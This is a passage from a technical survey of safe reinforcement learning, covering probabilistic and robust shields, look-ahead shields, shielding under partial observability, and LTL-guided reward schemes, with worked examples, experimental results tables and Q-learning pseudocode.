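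In the four-step task with $\nu = 0.1$, the first risky action adds 0.1 to the total risk. A second would add $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it. In the courtyards, however, either bad exit adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is exactly the limit, so the shield allows both and the drone always crashes. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it cannot guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

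The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case on the other branches and allows extra risk only after the agent's earlier actions have been safe enough to offset it. In the four-step task, it allows the risky action only at the last step, once three harmless actions have brought the highest possible total risk down to 10%. It guarantees that every agent stays within the risk limit, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as the classical shield.

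### Adding permissions one at a time

To guarantee the limit and still permit some risk, a shield can divide the permitted risk among the branches in advance. In the courtyards, it could allow the bad exit with probability up to 0.3 in the east and 0.7 in the west, for a total of $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.5$. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it guarantees the limit and could not accept any further policy without breaking it. They prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no algorithm that computes one directly, so they build towards it:

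1. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. It takes a choice that an agent has proposed, together with the history that led to it.
3. It adds permission for this choice after this history and computes the total risk of the most dangerous agent that the enlarged shield would accept.
4. If that risk is at most $\nu$, the permission stays. Otherwise the program discards it.

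The order matters because a useless permission granted early can use up risk that a better one would need. The choices can come from a log (the offline version) or from the agent's own runs (the online version). The online shield blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run onwards. Granting permissions in the middle of a run would break the guarantee. In the courtyards, for example, the shield could grant the east exit on flights that go east and the west exit on flights that go west. Each permission would be acceptable on its own, but together they would make the drone crash on every flight.

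The guarantee covers agents that act at random or remember the past. It requires a finite MDP with known transition probabilities and at least one policy that meets the risk limit. It applies to each run separately, so accidents can still add up over training.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a small corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task. The table shows some results for the smaller drone task and for power management. Each of the last four columns gives the probability of harm, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The "fixed margin" shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' method that adds a margin to the lowest risk instead of multiplying it.

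| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without shield | Classical | Fixed margin | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, seeks reward only | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone, cautious | 20% | 1.4% | 0%, 55% | 1.4%, 100% | 0.9%, 81% | 1.1%, 86% |
| Drone, acts at random | 20% | 96.2% | 0%, 72% | 5.2%, 84% | 0%, 72% | 0%, 72% |
| Power management, seeks reward only | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |

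The fixed margin often had no effect or made the shield as strict as the classical one. The relative threshold did worse. Each of these environments has a policy with zero risk, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the threshold permitted no risky choice for any value of $\delta$. The new shields stayed within the limit and allowed the reward-seeking drone two to three times as many of its actions as the classical shield did.

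The new shields restricted the cautious drone unnecessarily, a drawback that the impossibility theorem implies. They blocked 14% to 19% of its actions, although its total risk without any shield was 1.4%, far below the limit of 20%. The random drone did not benefit from the new shields, probably because it rarely repeats the same history. A version of the shield that ignores history allowed 81% of the random drone's actions at a risk of 2.7%, but only 24% of the reward-seeking drone's.

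The online shield also needs more computation than the classical shield. On the smaller drone task, it handled about 700 decisions a second instead of 2,700 and used 432 megabytes of extra memory instead of 1.7. The agents in these tests had finished learning or acted at random, so the shield's effect on learning is still an open question. The shield's decisions depend on history that the learner's state leaves out, which breaks the Markov assumption.

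### A risk budget as part of the state

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this problem by making the remaining risk part of the state. The method limits the expected discounted cost of a run, which bounds the probability of harm only if the designer chooses the costs accordingly. It needs no model of the environment. A neural network, the cost critic, learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

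The learner's state is a pair $(s,x)$, where $x$ is the expected cost it may still incur. The agent proposes a probability $p_a$ for each action and a budget $y_a$ that would go with it. Leaving out the discount factor, the shield then works as follows:

1. It raises any budget $y_a$ that is below $Q(s,a)$ to that value.
2. It computes the average budget $t = \sum_a p_a y_a$. If $t \le x$, the proposal stands.
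3. If $t > x$, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest estimated cost, $q$, with probability $\lambda = (t-x)/(t-q)$. This brings the average down to $x$.
4. If $x$ is less than $q$, the shield always takes that action.

After the agent has taken action $a$ and reached state $s'$, its new budget is $y_a - Q(s,a) + \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

In the four-step task, let harm count as 1, the starting budget be 0.1, and the critic be accurate. If the agent proposes the risky action with a budget of 0.1, the shield allows it. The agent's budget is then 0, so it can take only harmless actions afterwards. If the agent instead proposes it with a budget of 0.2, to leave enough for a second risky action, then $\lambda = 0.5$. In half of the runs, the shield substitutes the harmless action and sets the budget to 0. In the other half, the agent may take two risky actions. The total risk is $0.5 \times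 (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.095$, which is within the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that under this shield the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget, $\gamma$ the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The starting budget must also be large enough to cover the lowest estimated cost from the initial state. The theorem holds throughout training, but the bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of only 0.05, the extra term is 10, as large as the highest cost limit in the paper's experiments. Nobody can measure the largest error in a realistic environment, and it is likely to be greatest early in training, when the agent most needs protection. Where the safety-relevant transition probabilities are known, *Probabilistic Shielding for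 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers strict guarantees on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

ProSh can also reduce the reward the agent earns. The paper proves that shielded policies can match the best safe policy, up to a term that shrinks with the critic's error, but only if actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the budget rule gives every possible next state the same surplus, although the agent might use it better in some states than in others. The paper suggests learning how to divide the surplus.

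The experiments compared ProSh with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. In two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training. In two that required the robot to circle within a boundary, ProSh stayed below the limit after a short initial period. In the last two, where the robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, ProSh's average cost stayed or settled below the limit, but the spread between seeds crossed it.

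Only PPO-Saute, which tracks the remaining safety budget and uses it to reshape the reward, was safe on both goal tasks, but it earned almost no reward on them. On one of the speed-limit tasks, it was safe and earned more reward than ProSh. Two other algorithms earned more reward than ProSh on the goal tasks but exceeded the cost limit.

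## Shields built from learned or incomplete models

The main objection to shielding is that it requires knowledge that reinforcement learning was meant to make unnecessary. An engineer who can model how wind moves a drone has already done much of the work that trial and error was supposed to replace. Könighofer and colleagues accept that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. In a July lecture, *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) calls an accurate model the method's central assumption.

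Several methods weaken the assumption that a full model is available. Some estimate the model from data, some simulate a few steps ahead, and some work without probabilities or exact observations. Each relies on a different assumption in place of the full model.

### How many samples an estimate needs

The obvious way to obtain a missing probability is to try the action many times and count the outcomes. If a shield treats the observed share as exact, however, a lucky series of trials can make a dangerous action look safe. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error. For $m$ independent trials with true crash probability $p$ and observed crash rate $\hat p$,

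$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}}$$

Suppose that the shield may allow an action only if its crash probability is at most 0.05, and that the action's observed crash rate is 0.02. After 1,000 trials the margin is about 0.043, so the true probability could be as high as 0.063 and the shield blocks the action. After 10,000 trials the margin is about 0.014, so the true probability is at most 0.034 and the shield allows it.

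A shield relies on many such estimates, and a single wrong one can make it unsafe. If each of $k$ estimates has a probability $\tau$ of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as $k\tau$. To guarantee that this total is at most 5%, $\tau$ can be at most $0.05/k$. A model with 4,600 states and five actions has about 106 million possible transitions. Covering all of them widens the margin after 10,000 trials from 0.014 to 0.033, so the action with an observed crash rate of 0.02 fails again.

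Hoeffding's bound is simple but loose for rare events. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are computed directly from the binomial distribution. For 20 crashes in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.031.

Neither method can prove that an outcome is impossible. If 1,000 trials produce no crash, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the crash probability is still about 0.0037. Engineers can rule out unseen outcomes, at the interval's confidence level, if they know a minimum probability for every transition that exists. For example, suppose the drone reaches the same cell in all 1,000 trials and every real transition has a probability of at least 1%. At that confidence level, any other outcome would have a probability below 0.4%, so no other outcome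 exists.

### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield from these intervals. Their model is a robust MDP, which gives each state and action a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities instead of a single distribution. The shield treats the choice from each set as the move of an adversary. The lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ is the smallest solution of

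$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

with $\beta(s) = 1$ in unsafe states. For a rule in temporal logic, $s$ also includes the state of the automaton.

In the earlier example of the drone flying north from 4A, the crash probability was 0.05 and the remaining risk from 4B was 0.02, for a total risk of 0.069. If the 0.05 is an estimate from 1,000 trials, Hoeffding's margin raises it to 0.093. The total is then $0.093 + 0.907 \times 0.02 = 0.111$, even if the 0.02 is exact. A limit of 0.1 would allow the move under the point estimate but not in the worst case.

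The shield limits the risk of a whole run with a budget, as ProSh does. Before each step, the agent proposes a risk budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the plan if the worst-case average of these budgets does not exceed the current budget. In the two-courtyard example with a crash limit of 50%, the agent could propose a budget of 1 in the east and 0 in the west. If each courtyard has a probability of exactly 0.5, the shield accepts the plan. If the probability of the east courtyard is only known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case average is 0.6 and the shield rejects the plan. The agent could still propose 0.83 in the east, because $0.6 \times 0.83$ is just below 0.5.

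The soundness theorem establishes that every agent that obeys the shield stays within the risk limit on the real, unknown MDP. It requires three things:

- The true probabilities lie in the learned sets.
- The lowest worst-case risk at the start is within the limit.
- Any simplified model used for the shield preserves the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

The experiments used 95% confidence for the whole learned model. The remaining 5% is separate from the risk allowed per run, because if the learned sets miss a true probability, the theorem's guarantee does not hold for any run.

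By the optimality theorem, if the program has computed $\beta$ exactly, then for every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the sets, some permitted policy earns at least as much reward. The theorem also requires the sequence of simplified states and actions to determine the sequence of real states. For example, a shield for *Pac-Man* can ignore the dots because the player's path determines which dots are left. The theorem does not contradict the result of Heck and colleagues that no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some safe agent, because here the agent declares its plan for the branches in advance.

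For the unknown MDP, a further theorem bounds the reward lost to imprecise estimates. The loss disappears as the estimates become exact, but the bound is weak for realistic amounts of data. With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest model error of 0.014 and a safety margin of 0.1 below the risk limit, the bound is about 99% of the largest possible difference in return between any two policies. The experiments are therefore more informative about how much the shield reduces reward.

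Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of three tasks (managing a media buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and a small *Pac-Man* game with one ghost). They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and trained the agents with PPO. The robust shields met the required safety level in every test where the program could construct one. With few samples, rewards were low, and in a slippery version of *Pac-Man* the intervals were too wide for any shield to exist. With more samples, rewards approached those of agents using a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents using a shield based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes.

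These results average three random seeds, and each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. A single violation lowers the measured safety rate to 93%, so the tests are a rough check of the 95% safety rate required in ordinary *Pac-Man*. The method also needs a lot of data. The shield's model of *Pac-Man* has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples in each state requires 92 million simulated steps for every available action.

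### Looking a few steps ahead in a simulator

A shield does not need a written model if it can test actions in a simulator that reproduces the environment exactly. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) did this for Atari games, whose rules are hidden inside an emulator of the original console. They wrote 43 safety properties, such as not overheating the gun in *Assault*. All the trained agents they examined violated 24 of these properties, including some that are easy to satisfy.

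Before each action, their shield copies the current state of the game and works as follows:

1. It simulates the agent's own policy for $H$ steps. If no violation occurs, the agent carries out its action.
2. If a violation occurs, the program goes back and searches for other sequences of $H$ safe steps.
3. The agent takes its most preferred action that begins such a sequence.
4. If no safe sequence exists, the agent follows its original policy.

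With 18 actions and $H=5$, there are up to $18^5$ (about 1.9 million) sequences to check. The search is usually much shorter because the agent's own policy is safe in most states.

The shield guarantees that the agent starts a safe sequence of $H$ steps whenever one exists. This is weaker than keeping the agent in a winning region, because every continuation after step $H$ may lead to a violation. The guarantee is enough to prevent overheating in *Assault*, where the agent can stop firing just before the gun overheats. It is not enough in *Bowling*, where the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins, far beyond the shield's horizon.

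Giacobbe and Kroening tested the shield with $H=5$ on two trained agents, using 30 runs per property. It removed all violations of the properties that depend only on recent actions. But 26 of the 43 properties for one agent and 21 for the other were violated in every run, with or without the shield. The method also relies on the games being deterministic once they have started. In a random environment, a sequence of actions that is safe in one simulation may be unsafe when the agent carries it out.

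### Looking ahead in a learned model

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the emulator with a model that the agent learns as it plays. It uses DreamerV3, a system of neural networks that learns to predict future observations and rewards from images. The only outside information about safety is a label marking each visited state as safe or unsafe.

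At each step, the program simulates 512 possible futures in the learned model. Each simulation covers 15 steps, and another neural network estimates the danger up to step 30. The agent may carry out its action if at least 99% of the futures contain no violation. Otherwise it follows a backup policy, which it learns by minimising predicted violations.

The required share of 99% is the 90% target plus a margin of 0.09 for estimation error. If the simulated futures came from the true environment, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee with 99.95% confidence that each estimate is within that margin of the true value. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove a weaker guarantee. It gives only about 75% confidence with 512 futures, and it requires the model's error in predicting the next state to be at most $0.09/30 = 0.003$ in every state. This error is the total variation distance,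 the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any event.

They call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant states may suffice. But even that takes a lot of data. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, their bound requires about 11 million trials of each action in a state to reach an error of 0.003 with 95% confidence. The theorem also doesn't cover errors in the network that estimates danger beyond step 15, or guarantee that the backup policy is safe.

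The method's benefits are therefore observed rather than guaranteed. The table gives total violations and best scores over 10 million training steps. The penalty method is a version of DreamerV3 that adjusts a penalty for violations during training.

| Game | Violations: no shield | Violations: learned shield | Violations: penalty method | Best score: no shield | Best score: learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
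| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The learned shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% without a meaningful loss of score, but at least 10,000 violations remained in every game. In *Enduro*, two unshielded agents of a different type had fewer violations. Each result comes from one training run, so some differences may be due to chance. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, also acknowledges the loss of strict guarantees and describes its probabilistic guarantees as incomplete.

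### When the agent cannot observe its exact state

An incomplete model is one problem, and incomplete observation is another. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation that may fit several states. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, handle this by keeping track of the set $B$ of all states the agent could be in. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

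$$B' = \{\, s' \mid O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\},$$

where $O(z \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s'$. The calculation only asks whether a probability is positive, so the engineers need to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

Suppose the water tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 2 litres and reads 92 while the valve is closed and free to switch. The true level is between 90 and 94. Opening the valve is unsafe above 93, so the shield keeps it closed. One second later the level must be between 89 and 94, because it can fall by at most 1 litre. If the gauge now reads 90, the true level is also between 88 and 92. Both ranges apply, so the level is between 89 and 92, and the agent may open the valve.

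A set of possible states can be unsafe even when each state is safe on its own, because the states may require different actions. For example, the agent must open the valve at 1 litre and keep it closed at 95 litres. If the gauge fails and both levels are possible, neither action is safe. The winning region therefore consists of sets of states, and the shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to another winning set.

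For a pure safety rule, Carr and colleagues prove that the shield is correct if the model includes every transition that can really happen. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an extra one could create a false route to the goal. The agent then eventually reaches the goal if it keeps trying all permitted actions, but the theorem does not bound how long this takes.

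They tested the shields on six small grid tasks with several learning algorithms. The table shows the average number of violations for REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, over 5,000 episodes, each of which can have at most one violation. In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes.

| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
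|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield taught the agent to avoid most unsafe actions, but only a permanent shield prevented all violations. Giving an unshielded agent the set of possible states helped it learn but did not make it safe. The shield made little difference to learning in *Evade*, where the agent has to escape a faster robot. An agent acting at random reached the goal in only 8% of episodes with the shield, compared with about 1% without it.

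The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits the size of the sets to keep the calculation manageable.

If a camera occasionally misclassifies what it sees, almost any state may be possible, so tracking every possible state is too cautious. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) assume that the system's dynamics are known and estimate its perception error rates from labelled data. As in robust shielding, they use confidence intervals for these rates. If the true rates lie within the intervals, every permitted action meets a stated minimum level of safety over a fixed number of steps. In four case studies, the method and its variants were safer than existing methods.

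### Where the first samples come from

Estimating a risk by trial and error can require the very accidents that the shield is supposed to prevent. At a crash rate of 2%, the 10,000 trials in the Hoeffding example would cost about 200 drones. The methods deal with this problem in different ways:

| Method | Source of the first information | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | Past data or a simulator | The data come from different conditions |
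| Look-ahead in an emulator | Simulated futures | The emulator differs from the real system |
| Look-ahead in a learned model | The agent's own experience | The agent causes harm while the model is still poor |
| Tracking possible states | A list of possible transitions | The list leaves out a real transition |
| Estimating perception errors | Known dynamics and labelled observations | The labelled data do not represent real use |

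Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method offers few guarantees early in training because the agent learns every component from scratch. They suggest starting from existing data or expert demonstrations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead relies on a safe backup policy computed in advance.

A simulator makes the trials harmless, but the statistical guarantee then applies to the simulator. If the simulated wind is too gentle, more samples only narrow the interval around the wrong probability. Records of real flights avoid this problem, provided conditions have not changed, but they contain few examples of dangerous actions because careful pilots rarely try them.

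Robust shielding handles such gaps safely. If an action has never been tried, the probability interval for each possible outcome runs from 0 to 1, so if a crash is possible, the shield allows for a crash probability as high as 1. With a risk limit of 5% per run, the agent could choose the untested action in at most one run in 20. But the intervals for different states and actions are estimated separately, so even thousands of safe flights at one speed do not narrow the interval for a slightly higher speed.

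## Turning a logical specification into a reward

A shield can keep an agent from doing harm, but it doesn't give the agent a goal, and the safety game used to build it handles only safety properties. Logically constrained reinforcement learning starts from the whole specification, including what the agent must eventually do. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) proposed translating an LTL formula into an automaton and rewarding the agent for progressing through it. The formula only affects what the agent learns, so the agent can still take actions that violate it.

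Take a robot that must visit a charger $a$ and a loading bay $b$ again and again and never enter a stairwell $u$:

$$\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,a \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,b \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg u$$

$\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,a$ means that at every moment another visit to $a$ still lies ahead, so the robot visits $a$ infinitely often.

### Limit-deterministic Büchi automata

Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, the journal version of the method, use a generalised Büchi automaton with several accepting sets $F_1, \dots, F_f$. If $\inf(\theta)$ is the set of automaton states that a run $\theta$ visits infinitely often, the automaton accepts the run when

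$$\inf(\theta) \cap F_j \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, f.$$

For the robot, three working states and a dead end are enough. The table shows which state follows each label, assuming that $a$, $b$ and $u$ are separate places.

| Current state | After $a$ | After $b$ | After no label | After $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$: start | $q_a$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | dead end |
| $q_a$: has visited $a$, $b$ is due | $q_a$ | $q_b$ | $q_a$ | dead end |
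| $q_b$: has visited $b$, $a$ is due | $q_a$ | $q_b$ | $q_b$ | dead end |

The accepting sets are $F_a = \{q_a\}$ and $F_b = \{q_b\}$. A run visits both sets infinitely often exactly when the robot keeps alternating between the charger and the bay and never enters the stairwell.

This automaton is deterministic, because each label leads to exactly one next state. However, deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. The standard exception is $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,a$, which requires the robot to eventually reach $a$ and then stay there for ever. A non-deterministic automaton handles this formula by guessing the moment from which the robot stays in $a$. But unrestricted guessing does not work in an MDP, because the right guess may depend on future random events.

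A limit-deterministic automaton restricts where guesses can occur. Its states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part. The accepting part contains all the accepting sets, is deterministic, and has no exit. In the translation that Hasanbeig and colleagues use, the initial part is deterministic too, so the only guesses are jumps from the initial part to the accepting part. A jump reads no label, and in the product MDP it is an extra action that the agent can take. For $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,a$, the agent jumps when it is ready to stay at $a$. If it then leaves $a$, the guess was wrong and the attempt has failed.

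Earlier methods used deterministic Rabin automata, which can also represent every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has pairs of sets $(G_i, B_i)$ and accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. Each pair needs its own reward scheme. For a formula of length $n$, the size of a Rabin automaton can reach $2^{2^{O(n)}}$, compared with $2^{O(n)}$ for a limit-deterministic automaton if the formula has no "until" inside an "always". For other formulas, the two types of automaton have about the same worst-case size. Size matters because the agent has to learn about every combination of environment state and automaton state.

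### Rewarding the visits that are still due

The method keeps a list, called the accepting frontier, of the accepting sets that the run still has to visit in the current round. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches a set on this list, which then comes off the list. When the list is empty, a new round begins with all the accepting sets except the one just visited. If every visit to an accepting state earned a reward, the robot could drive to the charger, stay there and collect a reward at every step without ever visiting the loading bay.

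The following pseudocode combines this reward with Q-learning:

```
translate the formula into an automaton with accepting sets F_1, ..., F_f
set Q(s, q, m) = 0 for every state s, automaton state q and action m

for each episode:
    s = initial state;  q = initial automaton state
    frontier = {F_1, ..., F_f}
    until q is a dead end or the step limit is reached:
        choose m: usually the action with the highest Q(s, q, m)
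        if m is a jump of the automaton:
            s' = s;  q' = target of the jump
        else:
            carry out m;  observe the new state s' and its label
            q' = the automaton state that follows q after this label
        if q' lies in some set F_j on the frontier:
            reward = 1;  discount = eta
            remove F_j from the frontier
            if the frontier is empty:
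                frontier = all accepting sets except F_j
                           (or F_j itself, if it is the only one)
        else:
            reward = 0;  discount = 1
        future = 0 if q' is a dead end, else the highest Q(s', q', m')
        Q(s, q, m) = (1 - alpha) * Q(s, q, m)
                     + alpha * (reward + discount * future)
        s = s';  q = q'
```

The program stores the current automaton state and updates it from each new label, without ever building the product MDP. A dead end is a part of the automaton that a run cannot leave and that misses at least one accepting set, so a run that enters one cannot satisfy the formula.

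The pseudocode of Hasanbeig and colleagues initialises the frontier and the step counter only once, before the first episode, but both need a reset at the start of every episode. The pseudocode also allows arbitrary starting values for the estimates. Since the program never updates its estimates for a dead end, a positive starting value would make failure look attractive. The 2023 version added the exception for a single accepting set. Under the earlier definition, the frontier in that case would stay empty after the first visit and the agent would never receive another reward.

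Suppose the robot moves along a corridor of four cells. Cell 1 is the charger $a$, cell 2 has no label, cell 3 is the loading bay $b$ and cell 4 is the stairwell $u$. The robot starts in cell 2, with both sets on the frontier.

| Step | Action | New cell | Automaton state | Reward | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 ($a$) | $q_a$ | 1 | $F_b$ |
| 2 | Stay | 1 ($a$) | $q_a$ | 0 | $F_b$ |
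| 3 | Right | 2 | $q_a$ | 0 | $F_b$ |
| 4 | Right | 3 ($b$) | $q_b$ | 1 | $F_a$ (new round) |
| 5 | Right | 4 ($u$) | dead end | 0 | The episode ends |

In cell 2, the robot should go right if the loading bay is due and left if the charger is due. Only a policy on the product MDP can do this.

At step 5 the robot falls down the stairs. The program did not check the action before carrying it out, and the fall brings no penalty, so the estimate for going right in cell 3 stays at its starting value of 0. The agent learns to avoid the stairwell only because other actions in that cell eventually get higher estimates. Until then, it rates going right no lower than any other action it has not found useful.

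The frontier must also depend only on the automaton state. In the example it does, because only $F_b$ is due in $q_a$ and only $F_a$ in $q_b$. If the automaton recorded only the current label, its state in an empty cell would not determine which visit was due. The reward would then depend on history that the learner cannot observe, which would break the Markov assumption. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that their translation always avoids this. With a different translation, the designer may have to add the frontier to the state.

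### What the theorem guarantees

In their central theorem, Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises expected return in the product MDP also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The proof uses a standard fact about finite Markov chains. Under a fixed policy, the system eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and whose states it all visits infinitely often. If this set includes states from every accepting set, the frontier keeps refilling and the rewards never stop. If it misses one, that set stays on the frontier, the next round never begins, and the rewards run out. With a reward of 1 and a discount of $\eta$ applied after each reward, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

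$$U^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\eta}\Big(\Pr{}^\pi(\varphi) + \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[(1-\eta^{J})\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the run violates } \varphi]\big]\Big),$$

where $J$ is the number of rewards that a run collects. $J$ is finite for every run that violates the formula, so the second term vanishes as $\eta$ approaches 1, and only the probability of satisfaction $\Pr^\pi(\varphi)$ is left to rank the policies.

The guarantee for a learning agent depends on several assumptions:

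- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent observes the correct labels.
- The frontier depends only on the automaton state.
- The discount is close enough to 1 for this particular environment.
- The learning algorithm finds the optimal policy. For Q-learning, this requires the agent to keep trying every action in every product state, with suitable step sizes.

The last assumption conflicts with safety during training, which Hasanbeig and colleagues treat as a separate problem. The cautious form of the method addresses it by restricting exploration.

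*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019), an earlier version of the journal paper, defines a policy as satisfying a formula if its runs do so with any positive probability. A robot that succeeds in one run out of a thousand therefore satisfies its specification. The theorem about the maximum probability of satisfying the formula is more useful, and the learner can also estimate this maximum. In the 2018 and 2019 versions, the learner counts the outcomes of each action and calculates the probability alongside the policy. In the 2023 version, it multiplies the highest learnt value in the initial state by $(1-\eta)$.

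If no policy can satisfy the formula, the method is supposed to find the one that comes closest by visiting the most accepting sets. That policy may not be the safest. Suppose the only way from the charger to the loading bay runs along a ledge from which the robot will eventually fall. Waiting at the charger is safe but earns only one reward. The method would send the robot along the ledge, because the robot keeps earning rewards until it falls.

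### How discounting can favour the wrong policy

The 2018 version applied an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$ to every step, and its appendix claimed that, for any $\gamma$, maximising the discounted return was equivalent to maximising the probability of satisfaction. This is false, because discounting also penalises delay.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a two-step route that succeeds with probability 0.9, or by a twenty-step route that always succeeds. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the routes have values $0.9\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^{20}$ respectively.

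| Discount factor | Two steps, 90% success | Twenty steps, certain success | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.882 | 0.818 | Risky |
| 0.999 | 0.898 | 0.980 | Safe |

The safe route has the higher value only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9942. If the short route succeeded 99.9% of the time, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.99994. No single discount factor works for every environment, and a suitable one depends on probabilities the designer does not know. The 2018 experiments used 0.9. The 2019 version assumes a "properly tuned" discount, and the 2023 theorem requires one close enough to 1.

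The pseudocode above avoids the penalty for delay by discounting only after a reward. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggested this rule in 2019 as one way to tune the discount. The short route is then worth $0.9/(1-\eta)$ and the long, safe one $1/(1-\eta)$, which is higher for every $\eta$. But $\eta$ must still be close to 1, because a run can collect many rewards before it fails.

Suppose a robot can patrol between $a$ and $b$ along a ledge, with a 1% chance of falling after each rewarded visit. It will eventually fall with probability 1, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0. It can also try a door that leads to a safe patrol route with probability 0.5 and otherwise traps it. At $\eta = 0.9$, the ledge is worth $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.99) \approx 9.2$ and the door 5, so the agent chooses the ledge and estimates its probability of satisfying the formula at 0.92. At $\eta = 0.999$,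 the ledge is worth 91 and the door 500. The agent's preference switches to the door at $\eta \approx 0.9901$, just above the range of 0.9 to 0.99 used in the 2023 experiments.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, fix the discounting problem differently. Each time the run makes an accepting transition, it has a small probability $1-\zeta$ of ending with a reward of 1. Otherwise it continues without a discount. A run that keeps making accepting transitions eventually earns the reward however long it takes, so the two routes to the goal are worth 0.9 and 1. On the ledge, this scheme gives the same 0.92 at $\zeta = 0.9$, so $\zeta$ must also be close to 1.

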